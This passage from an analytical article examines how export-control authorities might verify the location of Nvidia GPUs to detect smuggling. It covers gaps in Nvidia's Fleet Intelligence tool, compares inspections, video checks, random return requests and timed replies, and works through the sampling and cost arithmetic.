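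Customers can download an inventory report as a spreadsheet, which anyone can edit, so an auditor should get the report directly from Nvidia's service. Customers also choose how long the service keeps their data, with a default of 365 days. If a customer could shorten that to a few weeks, an auditor who arrived six months after a diversion might find no trace of the missing machines, so BIS would need to set a minimum period.

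### Chips the tool cannot see

Fleet Intelligence, like other checks that need a running chip, cannot track a GPU in transit. It would reveal a diversion during shipping only if Nvidia kept a list of chips it expected customers to enrol, with a deadline for each. Nvidia has not announced such a list.

Chips that stay off the network pose a similar problem. For them, the agent has an offline mode that saves its data to a file for a chosen period. Nvidia does not document any signature on these files, so an auditor would have to trust that the customer had not changed them.

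The requirement also leaves out owners that are not neoclouds, such as universities, telecommunications companies and manufacturers that buy GPUs for their own use. A smuggler who learns that neoclouds face additional checks can set up a shell company that claims to be in another business, such as bridge design. To cover such buyers, Nvidia would have to extend the rule to everyone buying in high-risk countries or use order size to decide who must enrol.

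The tool also does not cover remote use of a chip that never moves. Scott told the hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. IANS reports that the Commerce Department cited such use as the reason for its remote-access rule in November.

Nvidia said it was applying the rule worldwide. It had also warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU was 90% busy last Tuesday, but not whose job it was running. Enforcing a limit on clients requires customer contracts, billing records and checks on who owns the customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing power that cloud companies supply to each customer, and rate such audits as moderately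 effective and fairly intrusive.

### Comparison with inspections, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compared the main ways of checking a chip's location that could be ready within about a year. The first three columns below give their ratings:

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forge the papers |
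| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Set up labelled replicas |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Replace the feed with synthetic video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Film a staged room |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Put the requested serial number on another chip |
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | Use private fibre near a border |

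The "high" ratings describe what a well-run check could achieve. The alleged Super Micro scheme shows how an on-site inspection can go wrong, and nobody has yet published a large test of timed replies from GPUs in which people try to cheat. Nvidia hasn't shown that Fleet Intelligence uses timed replies, so the rating for them doesn't automatically apply to it.

Video is cheaper than a visit, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses tamper-evident cameras to watch nuclear material. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage and are each visible to another camera, so that nobody can cover one unseen. During a live tour, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes prepared or AI-generated footage harder to use. A good replica GPU could still pass either check, because the auditor sees only its outside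 unless someone also tests it.

A random return request avoids that difficulty. BIS picks some serial numbers and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, where staff examine them and send them back. Keeping replicas in the rack does not help an owner whose real chips are in China.

The number of random requests needed depends on what share of the chips is missing. If the whole shipment is missing, one request is enough. If a tenth of a large fleet is missing, 22 requests give about a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 1% is missing, it takes about 230 requests to get the same chance.

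Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, because data centres swap chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. In a data centre with 5,000 GPUs, that is about 22 replacements a year, so 22 return requests would double the number of swaps. In one with 50,000 GPUs, the same 22 requests would increase swaps by about a tenth. The method is therefore best suited to large sites, or to small ones where inspectors suspect that most of the chips are missing.

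The deadline is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a smuggler could fly one GPU from Shenzhen to Malaysia in a few hours and hand it to a courier there. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established shipping company, which helps show where the parcel was sent from but not where the chip was the day before. Requesting 20 chips at once would make the trip riskier, since someone would have to carry 20 valuable processors through customs.

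All these checks need an accurate list of what should be at each site, and Fleet Intelligence could help provide one even without a reliable location method. BIS's export records add up past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although operators in one programme for approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Inspectors could use a daily list of GPUs that have signed their own measurements to see which serial numbers to look for and which machines had recently stopped reporting.

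But the list covers only what customers have enrolled. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. For chips, that could include customs data, electricity use, resellers' tips and monitoring pages like those that led Lava to the B300s in China.

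Remote checks are the more cost-effective way to do the routine work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give the bureau enough resources. CSET found in simulations that timed replies were more cost-effective than physical inspection, and it concludes that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. For Fleet Intelligence to provide the timed replies, Nvidia would have to make each GPU sign the timed challenges, publish the method, and let outsiders try to fool the system from a server in the wrong country.
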